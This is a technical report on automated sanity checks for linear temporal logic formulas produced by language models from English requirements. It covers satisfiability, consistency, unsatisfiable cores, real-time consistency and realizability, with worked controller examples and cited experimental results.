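# Automated sanity checks on temporal specifications written by language models

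## Temporal formulas and what a sanity check is given

Temporal logic is a formal notation for stating how a system must behave over time. This report mostly concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An engineer can write a requirement such as "every request is eventually granted" as a temporal formula, and software can then prove that a design meets it, construct a system that does, or monitor a running system for violations. Writing these formulas by hand takes expertise that few people have, so researchers now use language models to translate requirements from English into formulas. Some of the translations are wrong, and Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) observe in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that a person without training in formal methods has a hard time telling which.

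Sanity checks are automatic tests that look for signs of error in formulas without needing a statement of what the requirement was intended to mean. They can test whether a formula contradicts itself, whether several formulas conflict, whether any system could meet them, and whether some part of a formula makes no difference. How much they can reveal about a machine-written formula depends on their input.

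### Traces and operators

A *signal* is a statement that is true or false at each step of a system's operation, such as "a request is present". A *state* records which signals are true at one step. A *trace* is an infinite sequence of states, one complete history of the system. The infinite length is deliberate: as Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, point out, operating systems and control protocols are not supposed to terminate. With braces around the signals that are true at a step, and steps numbered from 0, the line

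{request}; {cancel}; {grant}; ({}) forever

describes a request at step 0, a cancellation at step 1, a grant at step 2 and nothing from then on.

LTL formulas combine signals using temporal operators and the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Four temporal operators are used most often.

| Operator | It holds at step i when … | A trace on which it holds at step 0 | A trace on which it fails at step 0 |
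|---|---|---|---|
| X grant (next) | grant is true at step i+1 | {}; {grant}; ({}) forever | {grant}; ({}) forever |
| F grant (eventually) | grant is true at step i or at some later step | {}; {}; {grant}; ({}) forever | ({request}) forever |
| G ¬cancel (always) | cancel is false at step i and at every later step | ({request}; {grant}) forever | {}; {cancel}; ({}) forever |
| request U grant (until) | grant is true at some step j ≥ i, and request is true at every step from i up to j−1 | {request}; {request}; {grant}; ({}) forever | ({request}) forever |

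The operators apply to whole formulas as they do to single signals. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

"Eventually" includes the present, so a grant in the same step as the request counts. U requires its right-hand side to come true at some point, which the English word "until" doesn't necessarily imply. Newcomb and Ochoa say that *a* U *b* is true if *a* is true at least until *b* becomes true. This description fits the *weak until* (W) equally well, which, unlike U, also holds if *b* never becomes true and *a* stays true forever.

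The order of nested operators matters. GF ¬cancel requires that at every step, cancel is off then or at some later step, which means that it is off infinitely often. The trace that repeats ({cancel}; {cancel}; {}) forever satisfies this formula. FG ¬cancel is stronger because it requires cancel to stay off permanently from some step on, and the same trace violates it.

A formula divides all possible traces into those it allows and those it excludes. Two formulas are equivalent if they allow exactly the same traces, even if they are written differently. For example, G(request → F grant) is equivalent to ¬F(request ∧ G ¬grant). The *intended meaning* of a requirement is the set of traces that the people who wrote it would accept, and a translation is correct when its formula allows exactly those traces.

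Some translators target LTLf, a variant of the logic with finite traces, because a robot's mission or a car journey ends. The formulas look the same, but the verdicts can differ. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to use grant: grant ∧ G(grant → (X ¬grant ∧ XX grant)). On infinite traces, it means that a grant occurs at every second step. No finite trace can satisfy it, because each grant requires another grant two steps later. A tool that assumes finite traces would therefore raise a false alarm if the formula was meant for infinite ones.

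### A controller with one output

Consider a controller that gives access to some shared resource. It has two *inputs*, request and cancel, which the environment sets, the environment being whatever lies outside the controller: users, other devices, the physical world. It has one *output*, grant, which the controller sets. Three sentences describe what its designers want and what they take for granted:

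- S1, "every request is eventually granted": G(request → F grant)
- S2, "nothing is granted while cancel is on": G(cancel → ¬grant)
- S3, "cancel is off again and again": GF ¬cancel

S1 and S2 are *guarantees*, which the controller must satisfy. S3 is an *assumption* about the environment. Without it, a request could arrive and cancel could then stay on forever, in which case S2 would rule out a grant at each of those steps and S1 would fail. The full specification is the implication S3 → (S1 ∧ S2), so the controller doesn't have to satisfy the guarantees if the environment violates the assumption. The trace above, with its request, cancellation and late grant, satisfies all three formulas.

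Tools that construct systems from formulas need to know which signals are which. The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format, which Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier (2023), in *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2*, define, has separate places for them. The main part of a file for the example would read:

```
MAIN {
  INPUTS    { request; cancel; }
  OUTPUTS   { grant; }
  ASSUME    { G F !cancel; }
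  GUARANTEE { G (request -> F grant);
              G (cancel -> !grant); }
}
```

The file's header also fixes who moves first within a step. The controller here reads request and cancel before it sets grant, which makes it a *Mealy* machine. A *Moore* machine sets its output from its internal state alone, without reading the current inputs. A Moore controller could never grant safely here, because cancel might come on in the same step and violate S2, whereas a Mealy controller can check cancel first. Jacobs and colleagues state that if some Moore machine can meet a specification, some Mealy machine can too, but the converse does not hold.

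### From requirement text to proof

*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolchain, built around small language models, that has the stages relevant here. An engineer enters requirements in English, and the *translator*, meaning the language model together with its prompts and tools, produces formulas. In LTLGuard, a retrieval module first adds similar requirements with known translations to the prompt. A parser then reads each formula, and if parsing fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt. Formulas that parse go on to a sanity check, which in LTLGuard tests for contradictions among them. Any alarm goes to both the engineer and the model.

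Formulas that pass the sanity checks can go to three kinds of tool. A *model checker* takes a design and a formula and either proves that every trace the design can produce satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, a trace of the design that violates the formula. A *synthesis* tool takes the formulas alone and constructs a system that satisfies them. A *monitor* observes a running system and reports violations as they occur.

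All three use only the formula, not the English it was translated from. Suppose the translator loses the G in S1 and returns request → F grant, which applies only to a request at step 0. Given S3, a controller can satisfy this formula by issuing a single grant, at the first step with cancel off, and ignoring every later request. A model checker would correctly prove that it does. The error matters more in synthesis, because there the formula determines what gets built. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues recall a standing criticism that synthesis merely moves the difficulty from writing correct implementations to writing correct specifications.

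An experiment in *Natural Synthesis* (2026) indicates the size of the problem. The researchers took 57 circuit specifications derived from an annual competition for synthesis tools and wrote an English description of each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the descriptions into formulas and designed circuits from them. A model checker then tested each circuit against both the machine-written formulas and the original specification. Averaged over three runs, 33.7 circuits passed the first test, but only 25.7 passed both. On average, then, eight circuits per run were proved correct against the translation but not against the original. The number of faulty circuits is probably smaller, because the model checker may have run out of time on some sound circuits, and some of the English descriptions may have had more than one fair reading. The paper concludes that shifts in meaning are not the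 dominant problem. That seems right as a judgment on the translator, but an engineer who has only the machine-written formulas cannot tell the eight circuits from the others.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Thirty circuits passed against the reference, so about four per run met the original specification but did not pass against the translation. Syntax errors account for some of these, because a formula that does not parse fails verification regardless of the circuit.

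### Parsing errors and errors of meaning

A parser checks whether a string is a formula. It rejects "G(request → F", for example, because something is missing after the F. Many pipelines also check for unknown names at this stage. In NeuroSTAR, a formula is valid if it obeys the grammar and every signal in it belongs to a fixed list for the domain, so G(request → F granted) would fail for a controller whose output is called grant. Saha and colleagues send the translator the error details and ask for a repair, up to a fixed number of attempts.

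Errors of this kind can largely be prevented by engineering. As the model writes, LTLGuard can mask any next word or symbol that the grammar of LTL does not permit. This does not ensure that the formula has the right meaning. When Andresel and colleagues gave a model the sentence "Every message is eventually delivered", one configuration returned GF delivered, which parses but leaves out the message. That formula requires deliveries to keep happening forever, even if nobody sends anything, whereas the sentence calls for G(message → F delivered). The same configuration had correctly translated "Every request is eventually granted", which differs only in the words that name the signals. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B and all of LTLGuard's components switched on, 92.8% of the formulas parsed, but 38.5% had the expected meaning.

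"Expected" needs some care, because the English may not settle what the authors had in mind. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which might call for a grant in the same step, in the next step, or at some strictly later step:

- G(request → grant)
- G(request → X grant)
- G(request → XF grant)

No two of these are equivalent, and S1 differs from all three because it accepts a grant either at once or at any later time. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) defines a requirement as ambiguous if different experts would find different formulas plausible for it, and a formula as erroneous if no expert would find it plausible. GF delivered is erroneous by that definition. A plausible formula can still differ from what the requirement's writers wanted, which also makes it a wrong translation for anyone who relies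 on the proof.

### What each check receives

The term "sanity check" was in use in this field well before language models wrote formulas. A model checker returns a counterexample when it finds a violation, but usually returns only "yes" when it finds none. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) described sanity checks as further automatic reasoning that looks for errors behind such a "yes", whether in the model of the system or in the specification. One of the two leading checks in that survey, *coverage*, looks for parts of a design that play no role in the verification, so it cannot be used before a design exists. The other, *vacuity*, examines the formula. Fisman and colleagues, and later Barnat and colleagues, applied the idea to the earlier stage when engineers have only requirements, which is also the stage at which a translator produces its formulas. In this wider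 sense, a sanity check is any automatic test of formulas that is not given their intended meaning.

| Check | What it receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | one formula | Is the formula true of at least one trace? |
| Validity | one formula | Is the formula true of every trace, and so no constraint at all? |
| Consistency | a set of formulas | Does at least one trace satisfy all of them together? |
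| Realizability | assumptions and guarantees, the split into inputs and outputs, and the choice of Mealy or Moore | Can some system meet the specification whatever its inputs do? |
| Vacuity | a formula and a design that satisfies it | Does the formula hold of the design although some part of it plays no role? |
| Inherent vacuity | the formulas, in some versions with the split into inputs and outputs | Is the formula equivalent to a version of itself with an arbitrary value in place of some part? |

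As the middle column shows, the checks require different inputs. Satisfiability, validity and consistency need only what a translator already produces. Realizability also needs the signals classified as inputs or outputs, and if the translator misclassifies one, say by listing cancel as an output, the check is run on a different problem. Vacuity in its original form cannot be checked until there is a design.

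Nothing in that column describes which traces the authors would accept. The checks rely instead on a general expectation about specifications. For the first two checks, Rozier and Vardi state in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* that a formula that is unsatisfiable or valid must be the result of an error. This inference needs only the reasonable belief that people do not write requirements that nothing could meet or that everything already meets, so it requires no knowledge of requests or grants.

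Such expectations do not distinguish one requirement from another. Suppose one engineer wants every request answered, a second wants an answer only to a request made at start-up, and a translator returns request → F grant to both. The formula is correct only for the second engineer, but a sanity check returns the same verdict in both cases because it receives the same input.

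## Satisfiability and consistency: can any behaviour meet all the formulas?

At a minimum, some behaviour should meet all the requirements in a set. A trace satisfies every formula in a set exactly when it satisfies their conjunction, the single formula that joins them with ∧, so the same procedure tests one formula for satisfiability and a set of formulas for consistency.

Checking each formula separately would not be enough. Consider three formulas about a controller with a request and a grant signal:

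- G(request → F grant)
- G ¬grant
- F request

Suppose one formula requires that a request occurs, a second that every request is followed by a grant, and a third that no grant ever occurs. Each formula is satisfiable alone, and any two are consistent. All three together are inconsistent, because the required request must be followed by a grant, which the third formula forbids.

### Searching for a satisfying trace

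To check satisfiability, a program can translate the conjunction into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite graph that reads a trace step by step. It can't test traces one by one, because there are infinitely many and each is infinitely long. Each state records something about the steps so far, and each arrow between states carries a condition on the signals. Some states are *accepting*, and the automaton accepts a trace if reading it can lead through accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

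The first and third formulas above, G(request → F grant) ∧ F request, have an automaton with three states:

| From state | To state 1 if | To state 2 if | To state 3 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start): no request so far | ¬request | request ∧ ¬grant | request ∧ grant |
| 2: a request is waiting | never | ¬grant | grant |
| 3 (accepting): requests have occurred and none is waiting | never | request ∧ ¬grant | ¬request ∨ grant |

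On the trace {request}; {grant}; ({}) forever, the automaton moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, and stays there, so it accepts the trace. If some request never gets a grant, the automaton eventually stays in state 2 forever and rejects. Adding the second formula, G ¬grant, removes every arrow that requires a grant. Both ways into state 3 require one, so the automaton can't reach its accepting state and no trace satisfies all three formulas.

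In general, the program looks for an accepting state that the automaton can reach from the start and then return to. Because the graph is finite, any path that visits accepting states infinitely often must return to one of them. Barnat and colleagues look for such a cycle with a nested depth-first search, in which one search finds accepting states and a second looks for a way back to each. If there is a cycle, the finite path to it, followed by the cycle repeated forever, gives a *witness*, a trace that satisfies all the formulas. If there is no cycle, the formulas are inconsistent. Some solvers use other methods, and any of them could replace the automaton.

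The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but a program doesn't have to hold all of it in memory at once. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL satisfiability is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that memory polynomial in the length of the formula is enough to decide it, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it. No known algorithm always finishes in polynomial time.

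In practice, the check's running time depends less on the number of formulas than on their complexity. Working with the aerospace company Honeywell, Barnat and colleagues checked four sets of requirements, one for a toy model of a lift and three for real avionics subsystems. Engineers had formalized the requirements with a tool that offers sentence patterns. Checking a set of five formulas took 0.1 seconds. Of two sets with ten formulas each, one took 74 seconds and the other almost two and a half days, even though the slower check ran on a much larger machine. The formulas in the slower set were more complex, and some stated exact timings.

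### Finding the formulas that conflict

For an engineer with fifty requirements, an *unsatisfiable core* is more useful than the bare verdict "inconsistent". It is a small subset of the formulas that is already inconsistent on its own. *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (Vuotto, 2018) describes a simple way to find one. The program removes each formula in turn and tests those that remain. If they are still inconsistent, the formula stays out; otherwise, it goes back in. After one pass through the set, removing any of the remaining formulas would restore consistency. If the three formulas above came with a fourth, G(cancel → ¬grant), the pass would discard the fourth and keep the other three.

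This takes only one test per formula, but it finds a single core, and a set of formulas can have several. Barnat and colleagues give an example with four requirements on cabin heating. Under the first, requests for heat keep arriving and heating follows each of them. Under the second, fuel is finite, so heating eventually stops for good. The third provides for an override command after which no more requests may occur, and the fourth is an intricate timing rule. The fourth contradicts itself, while the first conflicts with the second and, separately, with the third. An engineer who sees one core at a time would fix one conflict, run the check again and find the next.

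Their tool therefore looks for all the smallest inconsistent subsets. The number of subsets grows exponentially, but many need no test, because every subset of a consistent set is consistent and every set that contains an inconsistent subset is inconsistent. In the heating example, the fourth requirement is inconsistent on its own, so six larger combinations that contain it need no test.

A core identifies the formulas that conflict but not which one to change. In another of their studies, a requirements engineer wrote requirements for an aeroplane's flight and landing to try out the method. The tool found two minimal conflicts among the six statements of required behaviour. One involved three requirements, and the researchers resolved it by dropping the requirement that the plane eventually be decommissioned. They could equally have kept it and changed a rule about landing speed. The choice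 depended on what the aeroplane was for, which was not in the formulas.

### Validity and redundancy

The same procedure can test for the opposite defect, a formula that rules nothing out because every trace satisfies it. Such a formula is called valid, and its negation is unsatisfiable. To test for validity, a program therefore negates the formula and checks whether the result is satisfiable. If it is, the witness is a trace that the original formula excludes.

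A formula is *redundant* if the other formulas imply it, so that removing it would not admit any new traces. The test checks whether the formula's negation is consistent with the other formulas. If it is not, no trace can satisfy the others and violate this one, so the formula is redundant. Validity is the special case in which there are no other formulas.

Suppose a translator turns two sentences into G(request → F grant) and request → F grant. The negation of the second formula is request ∧ G ¬grant, which describes a request at step 0 that never gets a grant. The first formula rules that out, so the second is redundant. The second sentence may also have been about every request and the translator dropped the G, or the authors may have repeated themselves.

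Redundancy is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than validity. Two of the aeroplane's six environmental assumptions were redundant. One was that the plane's height is not zero whenever it is not landing. This follows from two others, that the plane is on the ground only if its speed is at most 200 mph and that its speed is above 200 mph if it is not landing. Barnat and colleagues removed the redundant assumptions without changing which behaviours the specification allowed. In the Honeywell study, the redundancy test finished on three of the four sets and in two of them found one formula that followed from another. Someone checking a translator learns most from sentences that an engineer believes to be independent but whose formulas are not.

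### An experiment with three sentences

Andresel and colleagues tried a consistency check on formulas from a language model. They gave LTLGuard three sentences that cannot all be true: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The model translated them together into the conjunction of the three formulas at the start of this discussion, except that it named the output "granted" instead of "grant". The solver BLACK found the conjunction unsatisfiable. The researchers then reworded the second sentence in five ways that seem to preserve its meaning.

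| Wording of the second sentence | Its formula | Joined to the others with | Can a trace satisfy the result? | Formulas in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted" (original); "requests are not granted" | G ¬grant | "and" | no | all three |
| "no request shall be granted"; "requests shall not be granted" | G ¬request | "and" | no | second and third |
| "requests are never granted"; "requests will never be granted" | G ¬grant | "or" in one configuration of the tool, "and" in the other | yes with "or", no with "and" | none with "or", all three with "and" |

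In the second row, the model wrote that no request ever occurs, but the sentence says that no grant ever occurs. The set is still unsatisfiable, but now because G ¬request contradicts F request, and the first formula is not involved in the conflict. An engineer who saw only the verdict would correctly conclude that the requirements conflict and would have no reason to suspect the translation.

The core is more informative. It consists of the formulas for "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made". Those two sentences don't contradict each other, because requests could be made and never granted, so someone who compares the core with the English can see that a translation must be wrong. Andresel and colleagues conclude that satisfiability checking helps to detect translation errors as well as contradictions in the text. Their example supports a narrower claim. The specification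 would have been unsatisfiable even with the correct formula, so the error is exposed only when a person compares the core with the sentences.

In the third row, one configuration translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or". The joint formula is then

G(request → F grant) ∨ G ¬grant ∨ F request

and every trace satisfies it. The first and last parts are enough to show this. If a trace contains a request, F request holds. If it contains none, request is false at every step, which makes the implication request → F grant true at every step, and so G(request → F grant) holds. F request ∨ G(request → F grant) is therefore valid, and a further alternative cannot make it any less so.

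This formula passes a satisfiability check, so the translation error has hidden a real contradiction in the text. A validity check would catch the error, because no trace can satisfy the negation of the joint formula, which requires, among other things, that no request ever occurs and that some request occurs and never gets a grant. Running both checks takes little extra work, since the second is the first applied to the negated formula. Asking the model for one formula per sentence and joining the formulas with ordinary code would also help, because it would keep the model from joining them with the wrong connective.

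The experiment used only one set of three sentences, six wordings of one of them, and two configurations of the tool. Every version was contradictory in English. Andresel and colleagues report no result for a consistent set of sentences, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. It also omits the most important case for judging a translator, in which the sentences are consistent and the contradiction comes only from a wrong formula.

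### Whether the text or the translation is at fault

Researchers had to interpret failed consistency checks well before language models did the translating. In *ARSENAL*, Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014) presented a system that parsed English requirements and applied hand-written rules to their grammatical structure to produce LTL formulas. It then built a Büchi automaton for the formulas and reported an inconsistency to the user if the automaton accepted nothing. They noted that an unsatisfiable set could result from errors in the requirements or in their own language processing, and they measured the accuracy of the language processing separately to get a rough idea of how much it contributed to such results.

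On 188 sentences not used for tuning, ARSENAL's formulas scored 0.63 against reference formulas, on a measure that compares the parts of two formulas and equals 1 when they all match. With a translator of that quality, an engineer has good reason to look at the translation first when a consistency check raises an alarm. But the score doesn't measure how likely the translation is to have caused a particular alarm, because most translation errors don't produce a contradiction. For example, in translating "A Radio Infill Unit shall never initiate a communication session", ARSENAL's rules treated "never" as an expression of time and lost the negation. The resulting formula meant nearly the opposite of the sentence, but a unit can initiate sessions without contradiction, so a consistency check could detect the error only if another requirement ruled such sessions out.

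The solver receives only the formulas, so it cannot determine whether a conflict comes from the requirements or from their translation. When LTLGuard returns the unsatisfiable core to the model, the model may try to resolve the conflict itself. This would be a mistake with the original three sentences, because the requirements really did conflict and the formulas were faithful to them. The model could remove the conflict only by mistranslating a sentence. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of translation into first-order logic, which has no built-in temporal operators. They write that satisfiability checks and unsatisfiable cores provide partial feedback on meaning, but that standard theorem provers cannot determine whether a formula captures its sentence.

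### Traces in which nothing happens

A consistency check passes as soon as it finds one satisfying trace, and that trace can be one in which nothing of interest happens. Take these two formulas:

- G(request → F grant)
- G(request → G ¬grant)

The first formula requires a grant after every request, and the second forbids any grant after a request. Nobody could want both, but they are consistent because the trace that repeats {} forever contains no request and so satisfies both. Vuotto makes the same point with the requirement that every message is eventually received, which holds trivially in a system without messages.

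This is a serious weakness, because a large share of real requirements have this conditional form. Post and Hoenicke (*Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, 2012) formalized requirements from several automotive projects at Bosch and found that about two thirds fitted patterns of the kind "if P holds, then S holds as well" or "if P holds, then S eventually holds". A trace in which P never holds satisfies any such formula, whatever S is.

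Adding the formula F request exposes the conflict. When the request occurs, the first formula requires a grant at that step or later and the second forbids one, so the three formulas are inconsistent. For each formula of the form G(P → …), a tool can add F P to the set and repeat the check.

It should do this for one trigger at a time. Two triggers may legitimately exclude each other, as when a controller has one set of rules for left-hand-drive cars and another for right-hand-drive cars. No single trace would contain both, so a check that required both would raise a false alarm. Barnat and colleagues avoid this by having each addition require only that at least one of the system's behaviours include the trigger, and they show that no minimal conflict involves more than one such requirement. The additions do introduce the assumption that people don't write rules for events that can never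 happen. Vacuity checks, which look for parts of a formula that have no effect, develop the same idea further.

The translator's choice of signal names can also hide a conflict, because a solver treats two signals as unrelated unless a formula connects them. In a separate test of rewordings, one configuration of LTLGuard wrote grant for two wordings of a sentence and granted for the third, and Andresel and colleagues reasonably counted all three formulas as correct. But if both names appear in one set, G(request → F grant), G ¬granted and F request are consistent, although they would contradict each other if the names matched. Vuotto proposes a simple test for this kind of slip, which links requirements that share a signal and reports any group not connected to the rest. Here it would report G ¬granted. Numbers cause a similar problem. If "speed is at most 100" and "speed is at most 200"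 are two separate signals, a solver may return a witness in which the first is true and the second false. Vuotto's tool adds formulas that encode how such thresholds relate.

### Conflicts after a permitted beginning

Even with a trigger added, the check requires only one trace that satisfies all the formulas. *rt-Inconsistency* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) defines a stricter property for requirements with time limits. A set of requirements is *real-time inconsistent* if some finite beginning of a trace satisfies all of them so far, but every infinite continuation violates at least one. Otherwise, the set is *real-time consistent*, and any behaviour that has not yet broken a requirement can continue forever without breaking one.

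Their example concerns infrared lamps and a diagnostic signal. One requirement is that once the signal is on, the lamps may not stay off for more than 10 seconds. Another is that the lamps must stay off for 6 seconds after the signal has been on. Suppose the signal comes on at second 4, while the lamps are off, and lasts until second 10. Under the first requirement, the lamps must be on by second 14, but under the other they must stay off until second 16. Neither requirement is violated up to second 14, but a violation is unavoidable after that. A plain consistency check still passes the pair, because the requirements don't conflict when the signal is short.

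Engineers could repair this by weakening the second requirement, or by keeping both requirements and adding rules that limit the signal to 3 seconds and keep successive signals at least 10 seconds apart. Post and colleagues therefore place the defect between a contradiction, which engineers fix by removing something, and a gap, which they fix by adding something.

Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, adapted the definition to time that advances in steps, which brings it close to the traces of LTL. A pair of LTL formulas can show the effect:

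- G(request → (X grant ∨ XX grant)), a grant comes one or two steps after every request
- G(request → X ¬grant), no grant comes in the step right after a request

The two formulas are consistent even with F request added, since the trace {request}; {}; {grant}; ({}) forever satisfies all three. But no continuation of {request}; {request} can satisfy both formulas, because the first request can only get its grant at step 2 and the second request forbids a grant at that step. The earlier pair, G(request → F grant) and G(request → G ¬grant), also fails this property, even without F request added, because the beginning {request} has violated neither formula yet and no continuation satisfies both.

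A conflict of this kind seems to have occurred in ARSENAL's study of the temperature regulator in an infant incubator. During startup, one condition sent the regulator to normal operation and another, a timeout, sent it to a failure state. The formulas passed the satisfiability check because the two conditions do not have to occur together. They failed a stricter check, which tests whether any system could implement them, because both conditions could occur at once.

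Results from Bosch suggest that real-time inconsistencies are more common in practice than plain contradictions. Post and colleagues checked six sets of requirements that had already been thoroughly reviewed. All six were consistent, but three were real-time inconsistent, and the engineers responsible accepted these as errors. The repair to one set of ten requirements deleted two, changed five and added seven. Post and Hoenicke later extended the study to sixteen sets and found that seven were real-time inconsistent. They found no plain inconsistencies, although the check ran out of memory on two sets. The four Honeywell sets were also all consistent.

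The plain check may still be useful for machine-written formulas. Post and Hoenicke suspect that reviewers had already removed the outright contradictions from their sets, whereas nobody has reviewed formulas that come straight from a translator. The Bosch engineers had also checked the formal versions until they agreed that these matched the text, so the alarms pointed to flaws in the requirements. With an unchecked translator, the same alarms would be harder to interpret, because the translation could also be wrong.

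Real-time consistency, the stricter check, takes more computation. Jéron and colleagues report that it is demanding even on small examples, so to handle larger sets they start with a few requirements and add others only as needed to confirm or dismiss a conflict. They place it between satisfiability, which requires a single satisfying trace, and a game in which the system must respond to its environment at every step. Real-time consistency requires every permitted beginning to have a satisfying continuation, but the inputs in that continuation can be chosen freely. G(request → F grant) and G(cancel → ¬grant) therefore pass even without the assumption that cancel is off infinitely often, because any permitted beginning can continue with cancel off and a grant. The controller cannot choose that continuation, since cancel is an input and the environment may leave it on forever.

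## Realizability: can a system meet the formulas whatever its environment does?

A specification is *realizable* if some system can meet it whatever inputs the system receives. This is stricter than consistency, which requires only that the formulas can be true for some inputs. The incubator formulas in the ARSENAL study failed the realizability check.

### A game between system and environment

Realizability can be described as a game between the system and its environment. At each step, the environment sets the inputs, and the system sets the outputs after seeing them. (If the system is a Moore machine, it moves first.) The game produces an infinite trace. The system wins if the trace satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. A *strategy* for the system is a rule that fixes the outputs at each step from the inputs so far. The specification is realizable if some strategy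 wins against every possible sequence of inputs.

Without the assumption S3, S1 (every request is eventually granted) and S2 (nothing is granted while cancel is on) are satisfiable together, for instance by the trace in which nothing ever happens. But no controller can guarantee both, because the environment can make a request at step 0 and hold cancel on forever.

If we assume S3 (cancel is off again and again), the system can win by granting whenever cancel is off. This strategy never violates S2. If the environment satisfies S3, every request comes at or before some step with cancel off, and the system grants at that step, so S1 also holds. If the environment violates S3, the implication S3 → (S1 ∧ S2) is true because S3 is false.

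The system also has to choose its outputs without knowing the future. The formula G(grant ↔ X request) requires a grant at exactly those steps that come right before a request. Suitable outputs exist for every complete sequence of inputs, but a controller would have to predict the next request, and the environment can always do the opposite of what the controller predicts.

| Specification | Does some trace satisfy it? | Does every input sequence have a suitable output sequence? | Is it realizable? |
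|---|---|---|---|
| S1 ∧ S2 | yes | no | no |
| G(grant ↔ X request) | yes | yes | no |
| S3 → (S1 ∧ S2) | yes | yes | yes |

Some translation errors therefore show up only in the game. Suppose the translator renders S1 as G(request → grant), which requires a grant in the same step as the request. This formula is consistent with S2 and S3, even with F request added. But the specification is unrealizable, because the environment can send a request and a cancellation together, and then no output satisfies the specification.

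The verdict depends on which signals are listed as inputs and which as outputs. If the translator lists cancel as an output, the controller can keep cancel off, and S1 and S2 become realizable with no assumption. The check then passes, although no controller can keep cancel off when other people operate the button.

A winning strategy can still do things nobody wants. The controller above grants whenever cancel is off, even if there has been no request, because none of the three formulas rules that out. In *Spectra*, a paper on a specification language for synthesis, Maoz and Ringert (2019) describe a controller they synthesized for a forklift robot built from Lego. The specification was realizable and the controller met it, but the robot lifted again when it had already lifted cargo, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. They then added the missing guarantee that the robot never lifts when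 loaded and never drops when empty.

### Why the check is expensive, and a cheaper fragment

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that realizability for LTL is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time doubly exponential in the length of the input. Satisfiability is much easier and needs only polynomial memory.

The difference arises because a Büchi automaton can guess what will happen later, for instance that no further request will come. A satisfiability check needs only one trace on which the guesses are right, but in a game the environment chooses the future and can make any guess wrong. The standard methods therefore need a deterministic automaton, in which each step leads to exactly one next state. Making the Büchi automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase in size, after the one from building it.

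Many tools avoid this cost by accepting only a fragment of LTL, *Generalized Reactivity(1)* or GR(1). Its assumptions and guarantees may take three forms:

- initial conditions, which concern step 0;
- safety conditions, of the form G(…), which relate the signals at one step to those at the next;
- liveness conditions, of the form GF(…), which require something to be true infinitely often.

A GR(1) game needs no separate automaton for the formulas, because the values of the signals already contain all the information needed. With n signals there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, so the time to solve the game is singly exponential in n, as Ehlers and Raman (2014) note in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) describes the time as only quadratic in the size of the game.

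S2 and S3 already have the right form, but S1, G(request → F grant), puts an F inside a G in a way the fragment doesn't allow. Adding an output called pending fixes this. At each step, pending is on if grant is off and either request is on or pending was on at the previous step. Safety conditions can express this rule, and S1 then becomes GF ¬pending.

A solver can now work backwards from the states in which pending is off. It adds every state from which the system can reach one of them in the next step whatever the environment does, then does the same for the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. It also adds states in which the system can wait while an assumption remains unfulfilled, here the states with cancel on. The system wins if the environment leaves cancel on forever, because S3 then fails, and it grants if the environment ever turns cancel off. Because pending has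 to be off again and again, the solver then discards the states it could not add and repeats the whole computation with the rest until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *winning region*. The specification is realizable if the system can start in this region whatever the environment's first inputs are.

Maoz and Ringert found that GR(1), with extra signals of this kind, covers 52 of 55 patterns common in industrial specifications. More generally, *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) explains that the algorithms work for any assumption or guarantee that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. This excludes formulas such as FG ¬grant, which means that grants eventually stop for good.

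Rewriting a formula to fit the fragment gives a translator another chance to make a mistake. GF(request → grant) fits the fragment and looks like S1, but it holds whenever request is off infinitely often, even if nothing is ever granted. It is a sound substitute for S1 only if a request stays on until the system grants it.

### Cores and counterstrategies

When the check fails, an *unrealizable core* can help an engineer see why. It is a subset of the guarantees that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. A tool can search for one much as it searches for an unsatisfiable core, because adding guarantees never makes an unrealizable specification realizable, although adding assumptions can, as S3 did.

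*Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) uses the example of a controller for a three-floor lift. One core consists of three guarantees: the lift starts on the first floor, it does not move up when there are no requests, and it visits the second floor infinitely often. If no button is ever pressed, the lift cannot meet all three. The specification has six cores, and all of them include the rule against moving up without a request. An engineer could therefore make the specification realizable by removing or weakening that rule alone, whereas changing any other single guarantee would leave at least one core intact.

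A core can consist entirely of correct formulas. Without the assumption, the core for S1 and S2 contains both, though neither is wrong. The fault is that S3 is missing, which the core doesn't show because it lists only guarantees that are present.

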